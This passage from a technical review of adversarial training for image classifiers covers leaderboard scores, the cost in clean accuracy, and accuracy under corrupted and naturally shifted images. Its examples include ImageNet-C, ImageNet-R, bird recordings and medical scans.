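| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L (a large transformer), leader | 78.62% | 59.68% |

At least two published models score higher and are missing from these lists. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The improvement over the listed models is much larger on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a billion-parameter transformer trained on a web dataset of about 1.3 billion images, using small images and weak attacks for most of the training to save compute. This model, trained with the paper's AdvXL framework, has 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255.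 Both papers used AutoAttack, but the leaderboard has not evaluated either model itself, and the MeanSparse case is a reason to want that check.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

The leading CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard comes from an attempt to find out how far scaling could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained WideResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with a formula:

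L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E′ is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. β is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the β in TRADES. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. E′ equals E·(1 + FID)^k, where k is another fitted constant, so better images lower E′.

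With FID set to zero, predicted robust accuracy levels off at about 90% as N and D grow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human-level performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips of the time. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations.

The human figure comes from a small study in which people labelled images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best model. About 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label. One altered horse no longer looked like a horse to people. Croce and colleagues chose the leaderboard's budgets on the assumption that the true label survives every permitted change. For strong models this assumption partly fails, so a score of 100% isn't a sensible goal. The human figure also needs some care, because the attacks targeted the network and nobody searched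 for the changes that would confuse people most.

The predicted ceiling is an extrapolation from one family of networks, trained with one recipe on one small dataset. Later designs could follow a different curve, though the CIFAR-10 score of Wu and colleagues is only about one point higher.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

The two ResNet-50 rows in the table above show the cost directly: the adversarially trained network has 12.5 points less clean accuracy than the standard one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made this kind of comparison for 186 robust models on RobustBench. For each one, Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of a reference model with standard training, and repeated this with several kinds of reference. The mean gaps, in percentage points, were:

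| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of robust models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Their mean clean accuracy | 87.49% | 91.79% | 66.61% | 73.12% |
| Their mean robust accuracy | 53.44% | 76.36% | 32.12% | 46.69% |
| Gap to the best standard model | −12.01 | −7.71 | −29.47 | −17.88 |
| Gap to the best one up to the same year | −11.92 | −7.70 | −29.40 | −17.76 |
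| Gap to the median of the ten best | −11.79 | −7.50 | −27.19 | −16.73 |
| Gap to the median standard model | −11.41 | −7.11 | −24.34 | −9.48 |
| Gap to the same or a similar design | −7.59 | −3.50 | −17.47 | −8.52 |
| Gap to the same design only | −7.92 | −4.04 | −13.96 | −8.52 |
| Models in the same-design comparison | 41 | 9 | 10 | 30 |

The same-design row is the fairest estimate of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is 27 points behind CoCa, the best standard model on ImageNet at 91.0% accuracy, but a standard ResNet-50 is also more than 14 points behind. On ImageNet, where Bunzel found a direct match for all 30 models, the mean gap is 17.88 points when they are compared with CoCa and 8.52 when they are compared with standard models of the same design. More than half of the mean gap to CoCa therefore comes from other differences, such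 as network design and training data.

The comparison with similar designs covers 184 models, but 94 of them are matched to substitutes rather than direct counterparts. WideResNet-70-16, which is often used for robust training, has no published standard accuracy, so Bunzel used the figure for the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The substitutions matter most on CIFAR-100, where excluding them narrows the accuracy gap by 3.5 points and leaves only ten models. Accuracy losses also vary widely around the means. Among direct matches for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, they range from about 2 points to almost 16, and one ImageNet model is slightly more accurate than its standard counterpart.

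Even the direct matches may understate how much accuracy adversarial training loses. Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published sources, and for ImageNet chose the original training recipes over improved ones that came later. Many of the robust models also trained on more data. The leading CIFAR-10 model used 300 million synthetic images, although RobustBench lists it as using no extra data. A standard network trained on the same images with a modern recipe would probably do better than the references. Training both versions of each network under one protocol would settle this, but Bunzel leaves that to future work.

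### Is the cost inherent?

Some researchers think that no training method can avoid the loss. Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that reached this conclusion. In a made-up dataset that illustrates the idea, each input has one strong feature, +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each leaning towards the label by 0.04 with random noise of size 1. Adding up the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy, because the leans total 400 and the noise only about 100.

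An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.08 makes all the weak features lean the wrong way by 0.04, so that they look exactly like those of the other class, while the strong feature hardly changes. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 90% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must follow the weak features in at least nine out of ten cases where they contradict the strong one. The attacker can create that contradiction at will, so the classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed 9%. More data or a bigger network would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

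This proves that the trade-off can be inherent, but photographs may not resemble the made-up dataset. Experiments in which clean and robust accuracy rise together suggest that they mostly don't. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained one transformer design on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a generative model. Training on real images alone gave 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Using nine generated images for every real one raised these to 94.40% and 73.77%.

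Zhang and colleagues found that raising β, the TRADES setting that controls how much weight training gives to stability, increased robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 with plenty of generated data, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

Larger model capacity also helps. In the AdvXL experiments of Wang and colleagues, moving from a base-size to a large transformer on ImageNet raised clean accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8% and robust accuracy under PGD from 52.5% to 54.7%. Adding a dataset ten times larger, with the same number of training samples seen, raised them to 75.8% and 56.1%.

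More data and larger networks also help standard training, which weakens this argument. Clean and robust accuracy can both rise without closing the gap with standard training, and neither group trained a standard version of its networks for comparison. MixedNUTS, a system on the leaderboard that combines a standard classifier with an adversarially trained one, provides stronger evidence. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leader. It gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, so most of the leader's loss of clean accuracy can't be necessary for that level of robustness.

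The training procedure may also be part of the problem. In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues argue that it is hard to train a single network to do well on both clean and attacked images, because the two goals conflict. They train two copies, one on each kind of image, and periodically replace both with an average of their weights. They also review work by researchers who blame overly strong adversarial examples and weaken the attack during training.

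Some of the accuracy loss is probably unavoidable at the usual perturbation budget. If an attack can change a picture of a horse until it no longer looks like one, adversarial training still labels it "horse", and this must interfere with recognising whatever the picture now resembles. That part of the loss should shrink if attackers may only make changes that preserve the content. The evidence suggests that the rest comes from data, capacity and training method rather than a fixed law, although nobody has yet eliminated it on the harder datasets.

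All of these scores come from test images with the same source as the training images, and the attacks on the leaderboard stay within a fixed norm and budget. The scores do not measure accuracy in fog, resistance to attack on shifted images, or confidence on a picture of something outside the trained classes. They still matter for comparing models on shifted images, because a model that starts eight points behind on ordinary images has to lose eight points fewer on shifted ones to reach the same accuracy.

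## Accuracy on corrupted and naturally different inputs

Adversarially trained ImageNet models tend to lose fewer percentage points than standard models when someone damages the test images. But they start so far behind that they usually still get fewer of the damaged images right. The clearest exceptions are certain kinds of noise and blur, and drawings and other renditions of objects. A study of bird recordings also found a gain. In all of these tests, nobody attacks the model. (OODRobustBench, which a later section covers, adds an attacker to tests of this kind.)

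### Corrupted copies of familiar images

The usual test for corruption shift is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and damaged them by computer in 15 ways:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
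- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- Digital: changed contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption type comes in five severities, so every image has 75 corrupted copies. Many of these corruptions, such as increased brightness, change pixel values far more than an attacker's usual budget allows. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the CIFAR test images. The related "-P" sets contain short sequences that change only slightly from one frame to the next.

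The simplest summary is the mean accuracy over all types and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich used the mean corruption error, which first compares a model with AlexNet on each corruption type c:

CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E_s is the model's error rate at severity s and A_s is AlexNet's. The final score is the average of CE_c over the 15 corruption types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

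Either average can make a method that helps only with noise and blur look like a general improvement, because seven of the 15 corruption types are noise or blur. As an invented example, suppose a method raises accuracy by 6 points on each of those seven types and lowers it by 5 points on each of the other eight. Mean accuracy rises by 0.13 points, even though the model got worse on most types. Adversarial training produces roughly this pattern of gains and losses, so results for separate corruptions are more informative than the average.

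### Newly collected images

For natural shifts, researchers collect new pictures of the same classes instead of editing old ones. The main ImageNet versions differ a lot in how their makers chose the pictures:

- **ImageNet-V2.** Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, again asking online workers whether each image matched its label. The main version has 10,000 images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the models they tested.
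- **ObjectNet.** Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked workers to photograph household objects at home, in assigned rooms and from assigned angles. This breaks the usual link between an object and its surroundings. Of its 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet.
- **ImageNet-A.** Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded labelled photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and kept the ones that a standard ResNet-50 got wrong. The set covers 200 classes.
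- **ImageNet-R.** Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

Researchers normally report plain accuracy on each set. When a set covers only some ImageNet classes, the fair comparison is with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images of those classes.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. This is mostly because ImageNet-A was filtered to keep only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Every purely adversarially trained model they tested scored below ResNet-50's 76% on ImageNet, so ImageNet-A could reveal very little about any of them.

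### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on ordinary images generally do better on shifted images too, so a higher score on ImageNet-V2 may show only that a model is better at ImageNet. To account for this, Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ordinary ones for 78 standard models. The points lay close to a line, and the fit was almost perfect on ImageNet-V2.

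Effective robustness is the distance above that line:

effective robustness = a₂ − f(a₁)

Here a₁ is the model's accuracy on ordinary images, a₂ is its accuracy on shifted images, and f(a₁) is the value that the line predicts. The line is straight only after a transformation of both accuracies:

log(f / (1 − f)) = s · log(a₁ / (1 − a₁)) + t

The constants s and t come from the fit. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 95% to 96% is a larger change on the transformed scale than going from 50% to 51%.

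An invented example shows why the drop in accuracy alone is misleading. Take a severe shift with s = 1 and t = −2:

| Invented model | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Points lost | Value on the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80% | 35% | 45 | 35% | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 12% | 38 | 12% | 0 |

The adversarially trained model loses seven points fewer, but it also started with less accuracy to lose. A standard model with 50% accuracy would be expected to lose just as much, so the smaller loss is not evidence of robustness.

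If it had scored 20% on the shifted images instead of 12%, its effective robustness would be 8 points, but it would still be 15 points behind the standard model on the images it is supposed to handle better. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images with a method minus accuracy on the same images without it. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

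The line could depend on network design as well as accuracy, though, as Taori and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for adversarially trained models because the standard models with similar accuracy are mostly small or old networks. A large adversarially trained network with 60% accuracy may differ from a small standard network with the same accuracy for reasons unrelated to adversarial training.

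### Noise and blur, fog and contrast

In 2019, two lines of work established that adversarial training affects accuracy very differently depending on the type of corruption. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that resistance to attack and accuracy in noise are closely linked. In the simplest case, the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from an image. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value then moves the image across the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

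Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies 1% of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. If the decision boundary is flat, it lies at an ℓ2 distance of only 0.23 from the image, since Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is 24 times the distance to the boundary. So a classifier that is right on 99% of noisy copies still has an adversarial example nearby. Doubling the distance to the boundary would cut the error rate in noise from one in a hundred to about two in a million. Real boundaries curve, but the calculation makes it plausible that adversarial training would help with noise.

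Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise or most kinds of blur but reduced it on images with fog or lowered contrast. Training on images with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

Yin and colleagues explained the pattern with spatial frequencies. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves describe broad changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves describe differences between neighbouring pixels, such as fine texture. Noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes are concentrated in low ones. The researchers added waves to test images, one frequency at a time, and recorded the models' errors. Adversarial training made models less sensitive to high frequencies and more sensitive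 to low ones.

The size of the budget also matters. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, noted that the literature disagreed on whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. They found that it can be a strong method if the budget is chosen for this purpose, which generally means a smaller one than for defence. It also worked better than training with Gaussian noise, because networks trained with noise tended to overfit to the noise level used in training. Combining it with data augmentation methods such as AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each image, brought further gains.

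Adversarial training at a much smaller budget could therefore help even if training at 8/255 does not, but such a benefit is no evidence that the strongest defences also handle corruption well.

### What 204 ImageNet models show

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including corruptions, attacks and several natural shifts. Robustness to corruptions and attacks seldom carried over to the natural shifts. Among the nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on corrupted images and −0.05 with robustness to attack.

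The individual models are more informative about adversarial training. The last column below is the average over the corruptions, which here include a few beyond the original 15:

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, in points | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.13% | −0.77 | 41.59% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.42% | 0.53 | 32.37% |
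| ResNet-50, adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 47.91% | 1.35 | 23.93% |
| ResNet-50, trained on Gaussian noise | 72.97% | 0.21 | 45.56% |
| ShuffleNet (a small network), standard | 60.55% | −0.27 | 23.58% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 78.31% | 0.27 | 47.81% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 62.34% | 0.58 | 35.77% |

On corrupted images, the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 is almost nine points more accurate than ShuffleNet, although the two have similar accuracy on ordinary images. This suggests effective robustness. But the same model is nine points less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, so standard training is better if the only goal is to classify corrupted images. The model trained at 8/255 is even less accurate. Training on Gaussian noise works better than all three, though noise is also one of the corruptions in the test.

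Ford and colleagues reported that saving corrupted images as JPEG files can change accuracy considerably, so Taori and colleagues tested most corruptions twice, once on the published files and once on images they corrupted in memory. They too found that adversarially trained models did worse under contrast changes.

On ImageNet-V2, the adversarially trained models have very little effective robustness. They score one point higher than their ImageNet accuracy predicts, but their ImageNet accuracy is 14 points below that of standard models, so they are still less accurate on ImageNet-V2.

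The results are better for small natural changes between video frames. Taori and colleagues used two datasets in which a model must correctly classify a chosen frame and up to 20 similar frames around it, with any mistake counted as a failure. This is the natural shift closest to an attack, because the score depends on the worst of several nearly identical images. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one dataset and 4.9 on the other.

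Their average relative robustness, measured on ResNet-50 versions, was still negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points. The frequency pattern also appears on the first video set, where effective robustness correlated positively with effective robustness to Gaussian noise (0.68) but negatively with effective robustness to fog (−0.59) and contrast (−0.61).

Among the natural test sets, ImageNet-R, a set of renditions, gives the strongest evidence for adversarial training. One network trained against PGD had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it classified more renditions correctly than its counterpart without adversarial training. It also had layers that filter noise out of its internal values, which may explain part of the gain. Across all the non-standard models, robustness to attack had a correlation of only 0.30 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R.

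AdvProp, the variant that keeps separate normalisation layers for attacked images, did much better than ordinary adversarial training, as its design would suggest. It raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on corrupted images from 62.77% to 68.92% under the same automatic augmentation, and its accuracy on ordinary images by 0.76 points. RandAugment, a different augmentation method that uses no attacks, brought the same network to 69.12% on corrupted images, but AdvProp was ahead of RandAugment by more than four points on the smaller EfficientNet-B5. An AdvProp model also had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R (57.8%) of any model trained without extra data.

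Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always help. The best such model lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with an expected drop of 8.6. Another network, trained on 300 million images, did slightly worse than expected. On ImageNet-R, training on large datasets gave up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, though those datasets may have contained many renditions.

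These comparisons use published models whose training differed in more than whether it was adversarial. They also date from 2020. The best purely adversarially trained model in the collection had 68% clean accuracy, about ten points below the current leader on RobustBench. The tests would be worth repeating with the newer models, which have a smaller deficit in clean accuracy to overcome.

### Corrupted CIFAR images

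*Generalist++*, the 2025 method that averages the weights of separately trained copies of a network, provides newer results on synthetic shift. Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity. The version below combines three copies, trained on clean images, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks:

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
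| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary adversarial training | 84.32% | 75.20% |
| | Generalist, three copies | 88.03% | 77.76% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | Ordinary adversarial training | 87.32% | 74.83% |
| | Generalist, three copies | 89.66% | 79.64% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Ordinary adversarial training | 60.10% | 41.44% |
| | Generalist, three copies | 62.68% | 49.07% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | Ordinary adversarial training | 57.74% | 42.10% |
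| | Generalist, three copies | 66.47% | 51.09% |

Generalist has higher accuracy on corrupted images in all four comparisons, but part of that gain comes from better accuracy overall. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it gains 3.7 points on clean images and 2.6 on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-100 with the same network, the gain on corrupted images is three times the gain on clean ones, which is harder to explain by overall accuracy alone. Effective robustness is unknown because these comparisons don't include a line fitted to standard models.

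Greater resistance to attack doesn't explain the gain on corrupted images either, since the Generalist ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has 43.23% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, about a point below ordinary adversarial training. Including a copy trained on clean images seems to matter more. Combining the clean and ℓ∞ copies gave 77.67% accuracy on corrupted images, nearly as much as combining all three, while combining the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 copies gave 76.41%.

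Every model in the comparison had some form of adversarial training, so we can't tell from these figures whether adversarial training gives better accuracy than standard training on corrupted inputs. The methods may also have used different data augmentation, because Wang and colleagues ran each rival method's own public code. In addition, Generalist's final network is a running average of weights, which can improve accuracy by itself.

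Some of the results for rival methods also look doubtful. MSD, which trains against several norms, has 82.91% clean accuracy with ResNet-18 but 45.79% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.03% on CIFAR-10-P. The 35-point drop on CIFAR-10-P is strange because the changes to the images are mild and ordinary adversarial training loses only about one point. A mismatch in how the images were prepared could cause such a drop, so these results aren't good evidence that training against several norms severely reduces accuracy on corrupted images.

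### A gain on bird recordings

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* is the most direct recent test of adversarial against standard training, and it uses a large natural shift. The training recordings are mostly clear examples of one bird, made by someone pointing a microphone at it. The test recordings come from fixed sensors in places such as the Amazon basin and Hawaii, and contain background noise and several species calling at once.

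The researchers turned each five-second clip into a spectrogram, an image of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. They trained two networks with about 88 million weights each. ConvNeXt is an ordinary image classifier, and AudioProtoPNet compares parts of the spectrogram with learned examples of each species. The baseline was standard training with the same augmentation, which already added background noise, masked parts of the spectrogram and mixed recordings together.

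Mean average precision measures, for each species, how well a model ranks the clips that contain the bird above those that do not, with 1 as a perfect score. Averaged over seven test sets, adversarial training raised this score from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. The largest gain was on the noisy Amazon recordings, where AudioProtoPNet rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Neither model improved on the Hawaiian recordings, and ConvNeXt lost 0.01.

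A variant that attacked the network's internal representation instead of its predictions helped less, with means of 0.39 and 0.41.

This is good evidence that the whole training method helped with a natural shift, on top of strong augmentation, but weaker evidence that the attacked inputs were responsible. The method was a version of TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, which also changes the network's weights in a harmful direction during training so that the network learns to tolerate such changes. The researchers also randomised the weights while generating attacks. The baseline used none of these techniques, so separating their effects would require a run with weight perturbation alone.

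The models became better at noisy field recordings but remained easy to attack. Training used a perturbation budget of 0.1 on the standardised spectrogram, but a multi-step attack with half that budget left every model with less than a fifth of its original score. At a tenth of the training budget, the best model kept roughly a third. One possible explanation is that the single-step attack used in training worked more like a demanding form of augmentation than a defence.

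The choice of budget may also have favoured adversarial training slightly. The researchers picked 0.1 using an eighth set of field recordings, so they tuned the method on shifted data, while the baseline had no comparable setting to tune. They trained each model five times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss, so the variation between runs is unclear.

They also found that test sets further from the training data tended to show larger gains. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the main method and 0.75 for the variant that attacked internal representations. Neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.79 with only seven test sets.

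### Other ways to change robustness

Two further studies from 2025 do not use adversarial training in the sense used here, but they help in judging the alternatives. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested the models on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and four kinds of synthetic change, including coloured shapes laid over the picture, and measured the share of originally correct predictions that became wrong.

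On average, models trained on ten times as much data had a failure rate 3.2 points lower, but models trained on more data also tend to be bigger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times as much data was associated with a reduction of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for ten times as many parameters. A DINOv2 model trained on 142 million carefully selected images had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close but did not beat it. This fits the uneven results that Taori and colleagues had found for large datasets, and suggests that the selection of images matters as well as their number.

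Zimmerli and colleagues also tested what they call adversarial fine-tuning, in which they trained a standard ResNet-50 for three more epochs with geometric masks over half of the images. The masks did not depend on the network's weaknesses, so this was closer to ordinary augmentation than to adversarial training. The network became much better at recognising objects behind masks with new shapes and rotations, but not behind masks in new colours, so even for a simple, visible change, robustness extended only to some variations.

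In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted a vision transformer to new tasks with seven methods, producing 231 models, and measured robustness repeatedly during fine-tuning. On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects, most methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under a small ℓ∞ attack of 1/255 peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%.

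Accuracy under natural shift showed no comparable collapse. Li and colleagues trained models on one style of image from the DomainNet dataset, such as clip art or photographs, and tested them on the other styles. Accuracy on the unseen styles rose along with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. Updating all the weights gave the best results, at about 73%, while training only the final layer gave about 61%.

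All of these models had standard training, and the seven methods differed in which weights they updated. The results show that accuracy under shift can stay high while resistance to attack is poor, but they don't show how training to improve that resistance affects accuracy under shift. The comparison is also limited because Li and colleagues measured resistance to attack on five datasets and accuracy under natural shift on a sixth. Measuring both on DomainNet, with and without adversarial training, would be a much better test.

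## Why adversarial training helps under some shifts and hurts under others

Adversarial training makes a model rely less on features that a small change to the input can reverse. Whether this helps on shifted data depends on what those features are. If noise or a different scanner would have made them unreliable anyway, the model may gain more accuracy on shifted images than it loses on ordinary ones. If they determine the label, the model has to rely more on whatever is left, which may be the background. This explanation fits many of the mixed results on corrupted and newly collected images, and several groups have tested parts of it.

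### Robust and nonrobust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. Take two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature so that its mean is zero and its variance is one. A feature is useful if it leans towards the correct label on average:

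E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst permitted change:

E[ min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is nonrobust.

The made-up dataset in the earlier discussion of clean accuracy has both robust and non-robust features, because a shift of 0.08 reverses the weak features' lean of 0.04 but not the strong feature's lean. If the attacker were limited to a shift of at most 0.03, the weak features would be robust too, so whether a feature is robust always depends on the attacker.

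Standard training uses both kinds, while adversarial training penalises the nonrobust ones.

### Learning from adversarial examples alone

These definitions would matter little if real images had no useful nonrobust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. They trained a standard classifier.
2. For each training image they chose a target class and added a small perturbation that made the classifier output that class.
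3. They relabelled the altered image with the target class. A person would see a dog with the label "frog".
4. They trained a new network on these images only and tested it on ordinary test images with the correct labels.

If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second should have been about 10% accurate, the same as guessing. Its accuracy was 63.3% when the target classes were random and 43.7% when each original class had a fixed target. Training on the original images gave 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

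The fixed-target version is the stricter test, even though its score is lower. With random targets, nothing visible in the picture predicts the new label, so the network can benefit from even a faint trace of a robust feature that the perturbation adds. With fixed targets, if every dog in the training set is labeled "frog", a network that relies on the visible shape of a dog will get the test dogs wrong. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, say they designed the fixed-target version partly for this reason. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that traces of robust features could account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets, but found no evidence of them with fixed targets.

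Wallace (2019) offered another reading in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. He trained a network to 63.1% test accuracy, kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labeled each with the network's wrong prediction. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wrong labels can therefore transfer much of what the first network learned, even without an adversarial attack. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this works only if the first network's features are useful on new images, which was their point. The reply seems right, but 63.3% is then a poor measure of how much nonrobust features contribute to a normal model.

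Some adversarial examples don't involve useful features. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network could not learn the task from them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues call these adversarial bugs in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), and detect them by checking whether four more networks, trained the same way from different random starts, also change their output. When they applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while those built not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct class 85.7% of the time.

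Adversarially trained networks resisted small attacks of both kinds. One effect of adversarial training is therefore to remove an individual network's blind spots, which has no obvious connection with shifted data.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that contained mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Standard training on that set produced a model with some resistance to attack. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, however, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained nonrobust features, so nobody has yet cleanly separated the two kinds of feature.

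### Brittle features that mislead on ordinary photographs

Nonrobust features can also cause errors on unaltered images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Only the standard network classified 10.00% of the images correctly, and only the adversarially trained network classified another 4.28% correctly. They attribute the standard network's errors on this second group to fine patterns that mislead it. When they removed the high spatial frequencies from those images, the standard network classified 31.8% of them correctly.

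The 4.28% figure probably overestimates the harm from nonrobust features, since any two separately trained networks disagree on some images. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but others replaced them, so its size hardly changed. That could also happen if many of these images lie close to the decision boundary.

### Five medical imaging tasks

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested both how useful nonrobust features are and what happens to them under a shift. They used five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images: PathMNIST (tissue samples), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). For each task they trained a WideResNet-16-8 in three ways:

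- Standard training on the original images.
- Adversarial training with the TRADES loss, using an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and β = 5.
- Standard training on relabelled adversarial examples, which they call the nonrobust-only model.

Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the separate classes. This prevents a common diagnosis from dominating the score.

The nonrobust-only models scored well above chance on all five tasks. They reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. The targets were random, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage Goh described.

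Mouton and colleagues then tested every model on MedMNIST-C, which applies noise, blur, contrast changes, JPEG compression and other damage to the test images. Two tasks show the trade clearly:

| Training and test images | PathMNIST | OctMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 88.55% | 82.90% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 76.08% | 72.60% |
| Standard, corrupted images | 24.89% | 27.72% |
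| Adversarial, corrupted images | 45.78% | 60.90% |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack at 4/255 | 57.45% | 59.00% |

On PathMNIST, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 12.5 points on ordinary images and raises it by 20.9 on corrupted ones. Adversarial training would therefore give a higher average accuracy once about 37% of a hospital's images were corrupted. On OctMNIST the threshold is about 24%. The standard model there did barely better on corrupted scans than guessing among the four classes.

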